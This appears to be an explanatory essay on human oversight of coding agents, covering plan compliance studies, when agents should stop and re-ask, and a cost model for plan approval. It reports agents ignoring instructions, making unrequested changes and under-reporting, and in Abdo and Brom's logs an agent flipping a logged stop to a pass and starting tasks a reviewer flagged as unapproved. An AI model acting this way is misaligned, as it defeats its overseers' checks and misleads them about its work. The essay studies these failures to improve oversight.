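In July and August 2025, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). When reviewing finished work, the developers relied heavily on the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and the researchers point to five who did so. One of the five reads the plan, objects to whatever looks wrong and ignores the rest: "I don't care what it does in between." Another, who had found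 that watching every step took too long, now settles the requirements, the technical spec, the interface design and the plan in turn, so that the model can "blindly follow" the resulting tasks.

Few of the 17 developers watched an agent at work. Most never looked at its reasoning during a run, and the others skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers think the developers rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so watching gained them little. One developer, though, reads and approves every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works.

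Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the researchers' own company. The interviews can't show whether the agents followed the plans, but other researchers have measured that.

### How closely agents follow a plan

The largest measurement of departures from a plan is Hirzel and Jabbarvand's analysis of 21,120 bug-fixing runs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the fix with tests. This plan was a general routine in the agent's standing instructions, and users had not approved it for a particular job.

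They scored each run on three fractions. Coverage is the share of the four phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. The overall score is

*compliance* = (*coverage* × *order* × *fidelity*)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result without running any tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of 0.63. The table shows average scores when the software repeated the plan to the agent every five steps. These reminders raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other models.

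| Model | Bugs it fixed | Bugs it did not fix |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added work of its own. When the researchers changed the plan to put editing before the reproducing test, the model still wrote the test first. On a small set of harder problems, compliance fell by 13% on average. All four models are weaker than today's leading ones.

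In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested instructions closer to those a user might approve. They attached about eight requirements to each of 358 real coding tasks, such as changing files only in a certain folder, reproducing the bug before fixing it, or reporting which commands the agent ran. The best of 19 combinations of model and agent software, which used Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but passed every check on only 19.0% of the tasks. Across seven of the models, agents followed about 67% of the limits on what they could change, 50% of the rules on how to proceed and 41% of the rules on reporting. Adding the requirements hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed, so a team that checks only whether the software works would not notice that requirements had been broken.

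Rates in everyday use seem lower, probably because ordinary requests contain fewer explicit rules to break. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify nearly 43,000 sessions in which developers at Meta used a coding agent. The agent did not follow instructions in about 16% of sessions and made changes nobody had requested in 6.6%.

### Forced departures and preferred ones

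A departure is forced when the plan is wrong about the existing system, so that a step can't work or the reason for it no longer holds. It is a preference when the step would have worked but the agent did something else. Devstral-small's early testing was a preference, since nothing prevented it from editing first.

When an agent is forced to depart from the plan, someone has to decide whether the plan is wrong and what to do instead. Whether the plan is wrong is a question of fact, so the agent should show the command it ran and the result, and a developer can repeat the test. What to do instead depends on what the replacement affects. If a file has moved, the agent can edit it in its new place and note the change. If the replacement changes what customers can do or which data the shop keeps, the owner has to decide, even if she can't follow the technical reason.

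When an approved step reflects a preference, the agent can propose a change, but the step stands until the person who approved it agrees. The owner should decide on changes that would alter the result, and a developer can decide on those that concern only how the code works. Extra checks are a reasonable exception to needing approval. Two of the models in Hirzel and Jabbarvand's study often ran a project's existing tests although the plan didn't call for it, which is useful and changes nothing in the product.

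An agent may say it had to depart from the approved plan when it only preferred to. The reviewer can ask what happened when the agent tried the step as written. If the agent never tried it, the departure was probably a preference.

A plan contains both instructions and descriptions, and a model may treat the two alike. Xu and Wu make this distinction for instruction files. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" describes the code and can be checked against it. In the shop's plan, "Keep every customer record" is an instruction and the claim about invoices is a description. If the description is false, the reason for the instruction is gone, but the agent can still carry it out. An agent that stops only when something blocks it would finish all twelve steps. It should instead consider whether the owner would have approved the step had she known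 the description was false.

Users seem to notice an agent's departures from a plan far more often than its failures to adapt. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6,623 failures from Reddit posts. In 763 of them the agent left the expected course, such as an agreed plan, and in only 35 it failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These counts don't measure how often either happens, because people post about what they notice. They may not notice that an agent is following a mistaken plan, since it delivers what they approved.

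### Step 7: the invoices survive

Suppose the owner has approved the original draft and the agent has reached step 7, refusing logins from deactivated accounts. To test the refusal, the agent creates a customer with an order in a test copy of the database. It then deletes that customer to clean up, but the invoice is still there. No step in the plan deletes a record, so the agent has found the false premise by luck. It has already built the status column, the button and the deactivation, but customers have not seen any of it.

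If the agent improvises, it may conclude that the shop no longer needs to keep the records and rewrite step 6 to delete them. Ana's record would then disappear and Ben's invoice would stay, which is closer to what the owner wants. But the agent has checked only one invoice, belonging to one test customer, and doesn't know what else would disappear with a record, such as an order that the shop has yet to ship. The restore screen in step 10 would have nothing to restore, and Carla would still get the newsletter. The owner approved a plan that began with keeping every record, but the button she gets would delete them.

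If the agent keeps following the plan as written, it completes the remaining steps and its tests pass, but the customers' addresses stay in the database and the shop sends emails confirming deletions that never happened. The agent may mention the invoices in its closing message, as Claude Code usually did with the conflicts in Xu and Wu's study. The owner would then have to notice one sentence in a report of successful work and realise that it undermines half the plan.

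If the agent stops, it could write:

> I have stopped at step 7 because the reason given in step 1 is wrong. When I deleted a test customer who had an invoice, the invoice stayed in the database. Steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10 depend on that reason. I have not changed the live database or checked what else a deletion would remove. Do you still want to keep customers' records after they delete their accounts?

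The owner can answer this without technical knowledge, and her answer also reveals the substitution, which she missed when she approved the plan. The message doesn't help with the mailing service, which the agent still knows nothing about. Stopping also delays the work until she reads the message, possibly overnight.

### When the agent must ask again

A rule that made the agent stop at every surprise would be unbearable. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through the command line, 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. The costly failure was repeatedly repairing the wrong problem, which occurred in 24% of failed runs but accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. The following rules are a suggestion based on these considerations. The agent must stop and ask for fresh approval if:

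- a reason or a statement about the existing system in the plan proves wrong and any step depends on it, even if the remaining steps would still work;
- it can't carry out a step as written, and the replacement would change what people can do, which data the system keeps or which outside services it uses;
- it wants to add a feature, or to do something irreversible that the plan doesn't mention;
- a step contradicts the request;
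- it has tried to repair the same fault three times without success.

The number three is a guess. In all other cases the agent continues and records the planned step, what it did instead and why. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues already step in when an agent misunderstands the task, picks an unsuitable approach or changes more than they asked, but an observer would rarely notice that a reason behind the plan no longer holds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes similar triggers.

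The agent in that 2026 paper can write a revised plan after approval if a test failure reveals a deeper problem, software packages conflict or the scope changes. The agent itself judges when this has happened.

Any such rule has that weakness, as Abdo and Brom (2026) found in their own work and report in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. They studied the logs of nine features in seven projects, from a Fortran program to books, under a workflow for Claude Code in which they approved every stage. Each task listed the files the agent could change. After each block of tasks, the coordinating agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory and had to stop if it found an undeclared change. It flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work in four. A file-syncing program caused three of those stops, and an agent's action caused only one. In another case, the coordinating agent logged a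 stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, but the work continued. Abdo and Brom were the workflow's designers and only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis, but the logs record these failures.

Software can enforce some limits regardless of what the agent decides, for example by blocking deletions in the live database. But it can't recognise that the reason for step 1 doesn't hold, so the owner depends on the agent to follow that rule.

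New approval for a change should also name the change. In one of Abdo and Brom's book projects, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. They replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent treated this as consent and added four tasks to the approved task file. A reviewing model flagged the tasks as unapproved, but the agent edited them and started them within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later ordered it to reverse the replacement. A reply such as "Yes, replace the figures" would have been consent. After any vaguer answer, the agent should restate the change and ask again.

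### Amending the plan, giving an instruction or restarting

When the agent has stopped, the owner can change course in three ways.

| Way | What it changes | When it fits | Main risk |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Amend the plan file | The text that later sessions and helper agents read | A few steps change but the goal stands | Old lines stay beside the new ones |
| Give a new instruction | The current conversation | The agent has slipped from a plan that is still right | The file still contains the old step |
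| Restart | The agent's context, and the code if the user also reverts it | The goal or a central decision was wrong | The agent makes the same mistake again |

An amendment lasts longest, so it needs the most care. The owner should replace the old line rather than only adding a correction at the end, because agents may otherwise keep following it. She should also have the agent list every other step and any finished work that relied on the old line. If the plan has a decision log, the change belongs there too. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no rule for changing the task file during a run, so their agents added numbered amendments and the two researchers approved them.

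Evidence is mixed on whether new instructions can correct an agent during a run. Two developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found such corrections inefficient and unreliable, and one of them said the agent doesn't get back on track even with the right context. At Meta, by contrast, a second program checked sessions at regular intervals and inserted a correction when it detected a problem. When the agent had drifted from its instructions and received one correction, it recovered in 1,429 of 1,627 cases (88%). A model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, so Nanda and colleagues can't say whether the whole job ended well. The two findings may be compatible, because Meta's program mostly reminded the agent of something the user had already asked for, while a developer who redirects an agent often has to replace an understanding the agent has already built on.

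The developer who distrusted redirection stops the agent, improves the prompt and starts again. The interviewees could afford this because computing costs mattered little to them. But restarting does not by itself correct a mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests from real projects, in which an unnoticed mistake became the basis for later work. Telling the agent once, from outside, that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, but starting fresh without that message did not.

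Leftover code can also cause problems after a restart. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on features that develop in stages, agents overlooked earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. A new session that found the status column in the shop's code would probably build on it. The owner should therefore have the agent revert its changes before she restarts, and include what it learned about the invoices in her new request.

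Restarting is the best choice for the shop because most of the plan depends on keeping the records. Restarting discards six steps of work, but only the button and the password check would have been worth saving. If the owner decided that she wanted deactivation after all, she could amend step 1 by replacing the false reason with "the owner's decision" and let the agent continue. If the agent had only forgotten the password check in step 5, she could correct it with one sentence in the conversation.

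### Checks after the run

The owner should check the finished work against her request before she looks at the plan again. If Ana's address is still in the database, it hardly matters whether the agent completed all twelve steps. Rereading the plan first would also remind her of its reasons for keeping the records, and she needs to judge the result without them. She therefore starts by trying the cases of Ana, Ben and Carla in the working shop.

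She shouldn't accept the agent's passing tests as a substitute. In *FeatureArc*, 45% of the stages where agents had aimed their own checks at every criterion still failed the researchers' hidden tests. *SpecBench* (2026) also found, in 30 programming tasks, that high scores on tests the agents could see considerably overstated how well they had met the specification, especially in longer tasks.

The owner next compares the changes with the plan, which catches things that her examples can't, such as a change to the checkout page that nobody requested. The comparison should start from the list of changed files in the version-control system (the software that records every change to a project), not from the agent's summary, since reporting was the weakest category in the study by Zhu and colleagues. She can give this list and the plan to a fresh session and ask which step accounts for each change,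 and which change carries out each step. She then compares whatever is left over with the departures that the agent recorded. A departure missing from that record deserves the closest look, because the agent either didn't notice it or didn't report it.

If the result meets the request but differs from the plan, the reviewer can accept it once she understands the difference. She should then correct or delete the plan file so that no later agent works from the old text.

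## When an approval step is worth its cost

If the shop owner approves nothing in advance and the agent builds deactivation, she later has to find the mistake, explain it, have the agent undo the work and check the new version. Reviewing the draft could spare her this, but it takes time on every task, even when the draft is sound. A small calculation can show when the reviews save more time than they take.

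### A model in minutes

The calculation needs seven quantities. The values below are for a medium-sized feature, and most of them are guesses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| *q* | Chance that a draft misreads the intent | 0.2 | Loosely supported by session logs |
| *d* | Detection rate | 0.5 | Measured, but on one-line specifications |
| *f* | Chance of a false alarm on a sound draft | 0.1 | Assumed, and lower than the measured rates |
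| *L* | Cost of a wrong run found later | 180 minutes | Assumed |
| *l* | Cost of correcting the draft | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| *R* | Cost of reviewing the draft | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| *F* | Cost of a false alarm | 10 minutes | Assumed |

Without an approval step, misreadings cost the owner *q* × *L* on average, which is 36 minutes per task. With the step, she always spends *R*. If the draft is wrong, she either catches the fault and spends *l* or misses it and later spends *L*. If the draft is sound, she sometimes objects anyway and spends *F*. The average is

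*R* + *q* × [*d* × *l* + (1 − *d*) × *L*] + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *F*

or 34.8 minutes, of which 18 come from misreadings that she reviewed and missed. Subtracting one average from the other shows that the step pays when

*q* × *d* × (*L* − *l*) > *R* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *F*

The left side is the time saved by catching misreadings, and the right side is the time spent on reviews and false alarms. Here they are 17 and 15.8 minutes, so the owner saves about a minute per task, far less than the uncertainty in the inputs. The next table changes one value at a time.

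| Change | Saved by catching misreadings | Spent on reviews and false alarms | Net effect per task |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| None | 17 | 15.8 | Saves 1.2 |
| A wrong run costs 40 minutes | 3 | 15.8 | Loses 12.8 |
| A wrong run costs 480 minutes | 47 | 15.8 | Saves 31.2 |
| The review takes 5 minutes | 17 | 5.8 | Saves 11.2 |
| The reviewer catches a quarter of misreadings | 8.5 | 15.8 | Loses 7.3 |
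| One draft in twenty is wrong | 4.3 | 16.0 | Loses 11.7 |
| The reviewer objects to 26% of sound drafts | 17 | 17.1 | Loses 0.1 |

With the other values unchanged, a wrong run has to cost at least 168 minutes before the step pays.

Published models of the same trade-off usually assume that reviewers catch every error. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewing an action removes all of its expected harm, so if errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when the harm exceeds the cost of a review and nothing otherwise. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds a penalty for errors, but only for decisions that the agent makes alone. With perfect detection, the owner's reviews would take 15.8 minutes and save 34, so the decision would be easy. It is close because real reviewers miss so many errors.

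### How good the numbers are

The value for *q* comes from session logs that Tang and colleagues analysed. They found about 4,340 episodes of misread intent in 20,574 sessions, or 0.21 per session. As a rate per draft, 0.21 is too high because some sessions contain several misreadings and many contain several requests, but the logs also leave out misreadings that no developer objected to in the conversation. The rate of all kinds of breakdown per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so *q* is probably falling too. *q* also varies by project. After a session with a breakdown, 52% of the next sessions in the same project had one too, compared with 34% after a session without one. Someone who normally skips the review therefore has a reason to read the next draft after a breakdown.

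The studies described earlier measured *d* and *f* on items much smaller than a plan. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study caught 49% of false specifications (*d*) and objected to 26% of correct ones (*f*). At those rates, the owner's reviews lose slightly more time than they save. A team can estimate its own *d* by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

With the values in the first table, reviewers would object to 18% of drafts, but Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. Raising *q* alone would produce that rate only if nearly three-quarters of plans were based on a misreading of the request, and raising *f* alone would do so only if users rejected more than a third of sound plans. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer a different approach. The model leaves out the benefit of those rejections, so it understates the value of the step for people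 who can judge an approach.

At the pace at which Ververs' colleague worked through agent-written documents, fifteen minutes of reviewing covers about 60 to 75 lines. A plan of 1,000 lines would take him more than three hours, so at *L* = 180 a careful reading would take more time than it saved, even if every draft were wrong and he caught every fault. The six-step check of the shop's draft takes around an hour, including the database test and the search through last month's bills. If it catches 90% of misreadings, it saves time only when a wrong run would waste nearly six hours or more. The owner can justify an hour for legal erasure, but not for a new discount banner.

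### Cheaper reruns and longer runs

Computing costs little compared with a person's time. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that on command-line tasks, one attempt by an agent, checked by a second model, cost $0.47 on average, or $0.77 with four rounds of checks. Building a feature takes more computing, but even ten times as much would cost less than 15 minutes of a developer's work. If the owner can spot a mistake immediately and do something else while the agent redoes the work, *L* may be closer to 40 than to 180, and the review would then take more time than it saves.

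For some work, Anthropic recommends letting the agent try something risky and going back if it fails. Claude Code makes this possible by saving the state of the files before each change. But going back undoes only changes the agent made with its file-editing tools. It doesn't undo a command that altered a database or emails sent to customers.

An approval step is worth more before a long unattended run, because the agent builds on its first decision for hours before anyone looks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 participants supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Participants checked the work either only at the end or also at points along the way. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5%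 when it came late.

Misreading the request is about the earliest error an agent can make, so this supports checking before the agent starts. It is weak support for plan approval in particular, because nobody in the experiment approved a plan and the tasks took about four minutes. The comparisons also cover only trials with an error, and when the agent makes no mistake, an extra check only takes time. Execution accounted for 78% of the total time, and the researchers counted all of it as lost time, which overstates the loss for a user who can work on something else meanwhile.

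*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also models errors that spread through later, unreviewed actions. With such errors, the best policy can be to review some actions and leave the rest to the agent. In one example, where the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers are invented, but it supports using the few reviews on actions that later work depends on, and much later work depends on the plan.

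The delay from an approval step also depends on when the plan is ready. An agent that finishes its plan at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning for an answer, so a 15-minute review delays the work by 15 hours. The owner can avoid this by approving the plan before she leaves and letting the agent build overnight.

### Irreversible actions

Some mistakes do far more damage than the average. Tang and colleagues judged that in 90.5% of their 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. In 11 episodes, the damage was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Even if the developer had lost a thousand hours in each of those 11, that would add only about 41 minutes to the average episode. If a wrong run otherwise loses 40 minutes, adding those 41 brings the savings from reviewing to about 7 minutes, still well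 below the time reviewing takes.

Rare disasters therefore don't justify reviewing every plan, because stopping the agent at the dangerous action takes less effort. The damage figures may be unreliable, though, since the model that classified the episodes matched the human experts on severity only 64% of the time. They also may not hold for unattended agents, because the developers in these sessions were present and objecting. Of the problems that the logs showed were resolved, 91% were corrected because a developer objected.

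According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can keep such questions rare. The software sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, then always blocks some, always allows others, and sends only the rest to a person.

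A check on irreversible actions would stop only the real deletion the owner wanted. It would not protect the shop from the original draft, which destroys nothing.

### Several people's interests

So far the model includes only the owner's minutes. If 300 customers close their accounts and later learn that the shop kept their addresses, they bear most of the loss. *L* should include their loss, although nobody can convert it into minutes with much confidence.

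A developer who skips the review saves 15 minutes, but a customer, a colleague in support or the next developer may have to deal with the consequences if the agent misread the request. An organisation can therefore reasonably require approval even where a developer would choose to skip it.

Suppose a colleague also catches half of all misreadings, independently of the owner, and takes another 15 minutes. Together they catch 75%, but the colleague's review saves time on average only if a wrong run wastes more than about five and a half hours. It is more useful to ask someone who knows what the owner doesn't, such as the person who manages the newsletter, to review only the part they know about.

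Teams may also discuss plans for reasons the model doesn't include. Laughing Meme's *socialize the plan* (2026) recommends getting feedback on the plan because generating the code is now a small part of the process that takes little effort. Talking about plans lets colleagues learn from each other, which they used to do by reviewing code.

### When to skip the plan

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to skip the plan if they could describe the diff in one sentence, as with a typo or a renamed variable. It considers planning most useful when users are unsure of the approach, are changing several files, or don't know the code.

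This is good advice, because someone who can describe the change itself has already made the decisions, which leaves the agent little to misread. But the sentence has to describe the change, not the result. "Let customers delete their accounts" describes a result, and the shop owner could not have said which tables and files it affects. The advice also needs an exception for irreversible changes. "Delete every customer who has not ordered since 2020" describes the change exactly, but a slight misreading could destroy the wrong records.

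Some developers would plan much less. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) gave the same exercise to 10 to 15 job candidates, who could use any AI tools. He found that the longer they spent planning, the longer and more complex their implementation became. He doesn't know why. Planning may lead an agent to propose more than the task needs, as the shop's agent did with the restore screen, or less confident candidates may both plan more and build more slowly. This is still a useful warning, because the model assumes that planning doesn't make the job bigger.

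Better models will misread some requests less often, but they can't find a preference that appears nowhere in the request or the project. In February 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, suggested that better models might soon make plan mode unnecessary. Asked in The Light Cone's *inside claude code with its creator boris cherny* whether that could happen within six months, he answered "Maybe in a month". Anthropic still documented plan mode in September.

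### Automatic mode as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the September documentation, sessions that used an Enterprise plan or an API key still started in Manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans.

Besides its test with paid testers, Anthropic cites production data to support the change. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and Anthropic did the grading with its own pipeline. The figures also don't measure whether the agent built the right thing.

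The new default makes plan approval more important for catching misreadings. In Manual mode, a user who skipped planning would still see each edit before it happened. In auto mode, the agent works longer without pausing, so a wrong start can waste more work. Anthropic also says the mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The company recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts the general direction. Approving a plan is one way to gain that trust, but in a session that starts in auto mode, the user has to ask for a plan.

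### The argument against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that developers should stop requiring people to inspect code before accepting it. He says that agents can find defects, enforce conventions and explain changes at lower cost, and that reviewers of agent-written code end up approving it because it looks right and the tests pass. He adds that agents produce code faster than people can read it, so work waits for a review that provides little assurance. He proposes that independent agents review the code and call in a person when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

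The paper contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence is that agents have become good at fixing reported bugs, which requires different skills from finding faults in someone else's work. When Yang and colleagues had coding agents review instruction files, the agents found fewer than one in ten of the concerns that people had raised.

Monperrus's criticism of human reviewers also applies to plans, which can look as convincing as code and pile up just as quickly. But his remedy of using an independent agent doesn't work for plans, because that agent has no better access to the owner's intent than the agent that wrote the draft. He would keep human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has, and he expects developers to spend more of their time specifying what they want. His argument is therefore a reason not to have people review plans for technical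 quality, but the owner can still usefully check whether "deactivated" is what she meant.

### The case for requiring approval

Tane says separating planning from coding is the most important thing he does, because it prevents wasted effort and keeps him in control. In Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain argues for a similar checkpoint for teams. He says people can no longer check all the code that agents write, and should review specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line diffs. He notes that software teams have moved their checkpoints before, when they replaced sign-offs at the end of each project phase with continuous automated testing.

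The most detailed defence is Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*. It recommends that engineers review the design while they can still change course by editing a document, and revise the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could carry it out. Engineers approve routine changes themselves, and higher-risk ones go to a technical lead or an architect. To check whether this works, the lesson suggests tracking how many changes a team accepts after the first attempt and how often it has to redo work. A team that does so would gradually replace the guesses for *q* and *L* with its own figures.

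The best reason for a fixed rule is that people are bad at predicting which requests an agent will misread. The owner would have skipped the plan for account deletion if she had relied on her own judgment, because her request seemed perfectly clear to her. Requiring a plan for a typo takes only a minute, but the larger risk is that approving trivial plans becomes a habit. A rule that requires plans only for certain kinds of change, such as those that affect stored data, payments or what customers can do, avoids both problems.

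### Alternatives to approving the draft

The owner has other ways to keep control of the result, and she can combine them.

| What the person does | When it fits | What it costs the person | What it misses |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Approves the draft before work starts | A wrong run would cost hours, or the result is hard to judge from outside | Reading every draft | Perhaps half of misreadings |
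| Approves the finished result | Mistakes show quickly and the agent can undo them | One check at the end, plus the wrong runs | Faults that don't show, such as stored addresses |
| Chooses among several cheap attempts | The person knows the right result on seeing it, and the agent works on a copy | Comparing the results | A misreading that all the attempts share |
| Approves only irreversible steps | Routine work includes a few dangerous actions | A few prompts | Misreadings that destroy nothing |
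| Answers the agent's questions about open choices | Most of the work is routine but some choices matter | A sentence per question | Choices that the agent makes without noticing |

Approving the result has become harder as agents have become faster. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. He also thinks a solo developer with no users needs a different approach from a team with a ten-year-old application. For the solo developer, *L* is little more than the time it takes to try again.

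Developers can now ask an agent for several attempts at the same task. Kent Beck, in *party of one for code review*, describes exploring three implementations because writing the code is no longer the bottleneck. The attempts are unlikely to be independent. If they were, an agent that misreads a request 20% of the time would get all three wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred. But Tang and colleagues attributed 44% of misreadings to gaps in the developer's request, and three attempts at the same incomplete request may well fill a gap in the same way. Asking for attempts that handle the customer's data differently would help more than just asking for three versions.

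*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design for the last row of the table. The agent checks a plan for ambiguity just before carrying it out and asks the user only about unresolved choices with real consequences. It must also review its results before reporting if it has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. This requires very little from the user, but the shop's agent had resolved "delete" without noticing that there was a choice, so it would not have asked about it.

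The owner should approve a one-page plan for account deletion first, because she can't see from the shop's website whether the addresses are gone. She should also keep a separate confirmation for deletions in the live database. If she then asks the agent to change the button's colour, she can skip the plan and look at the button.
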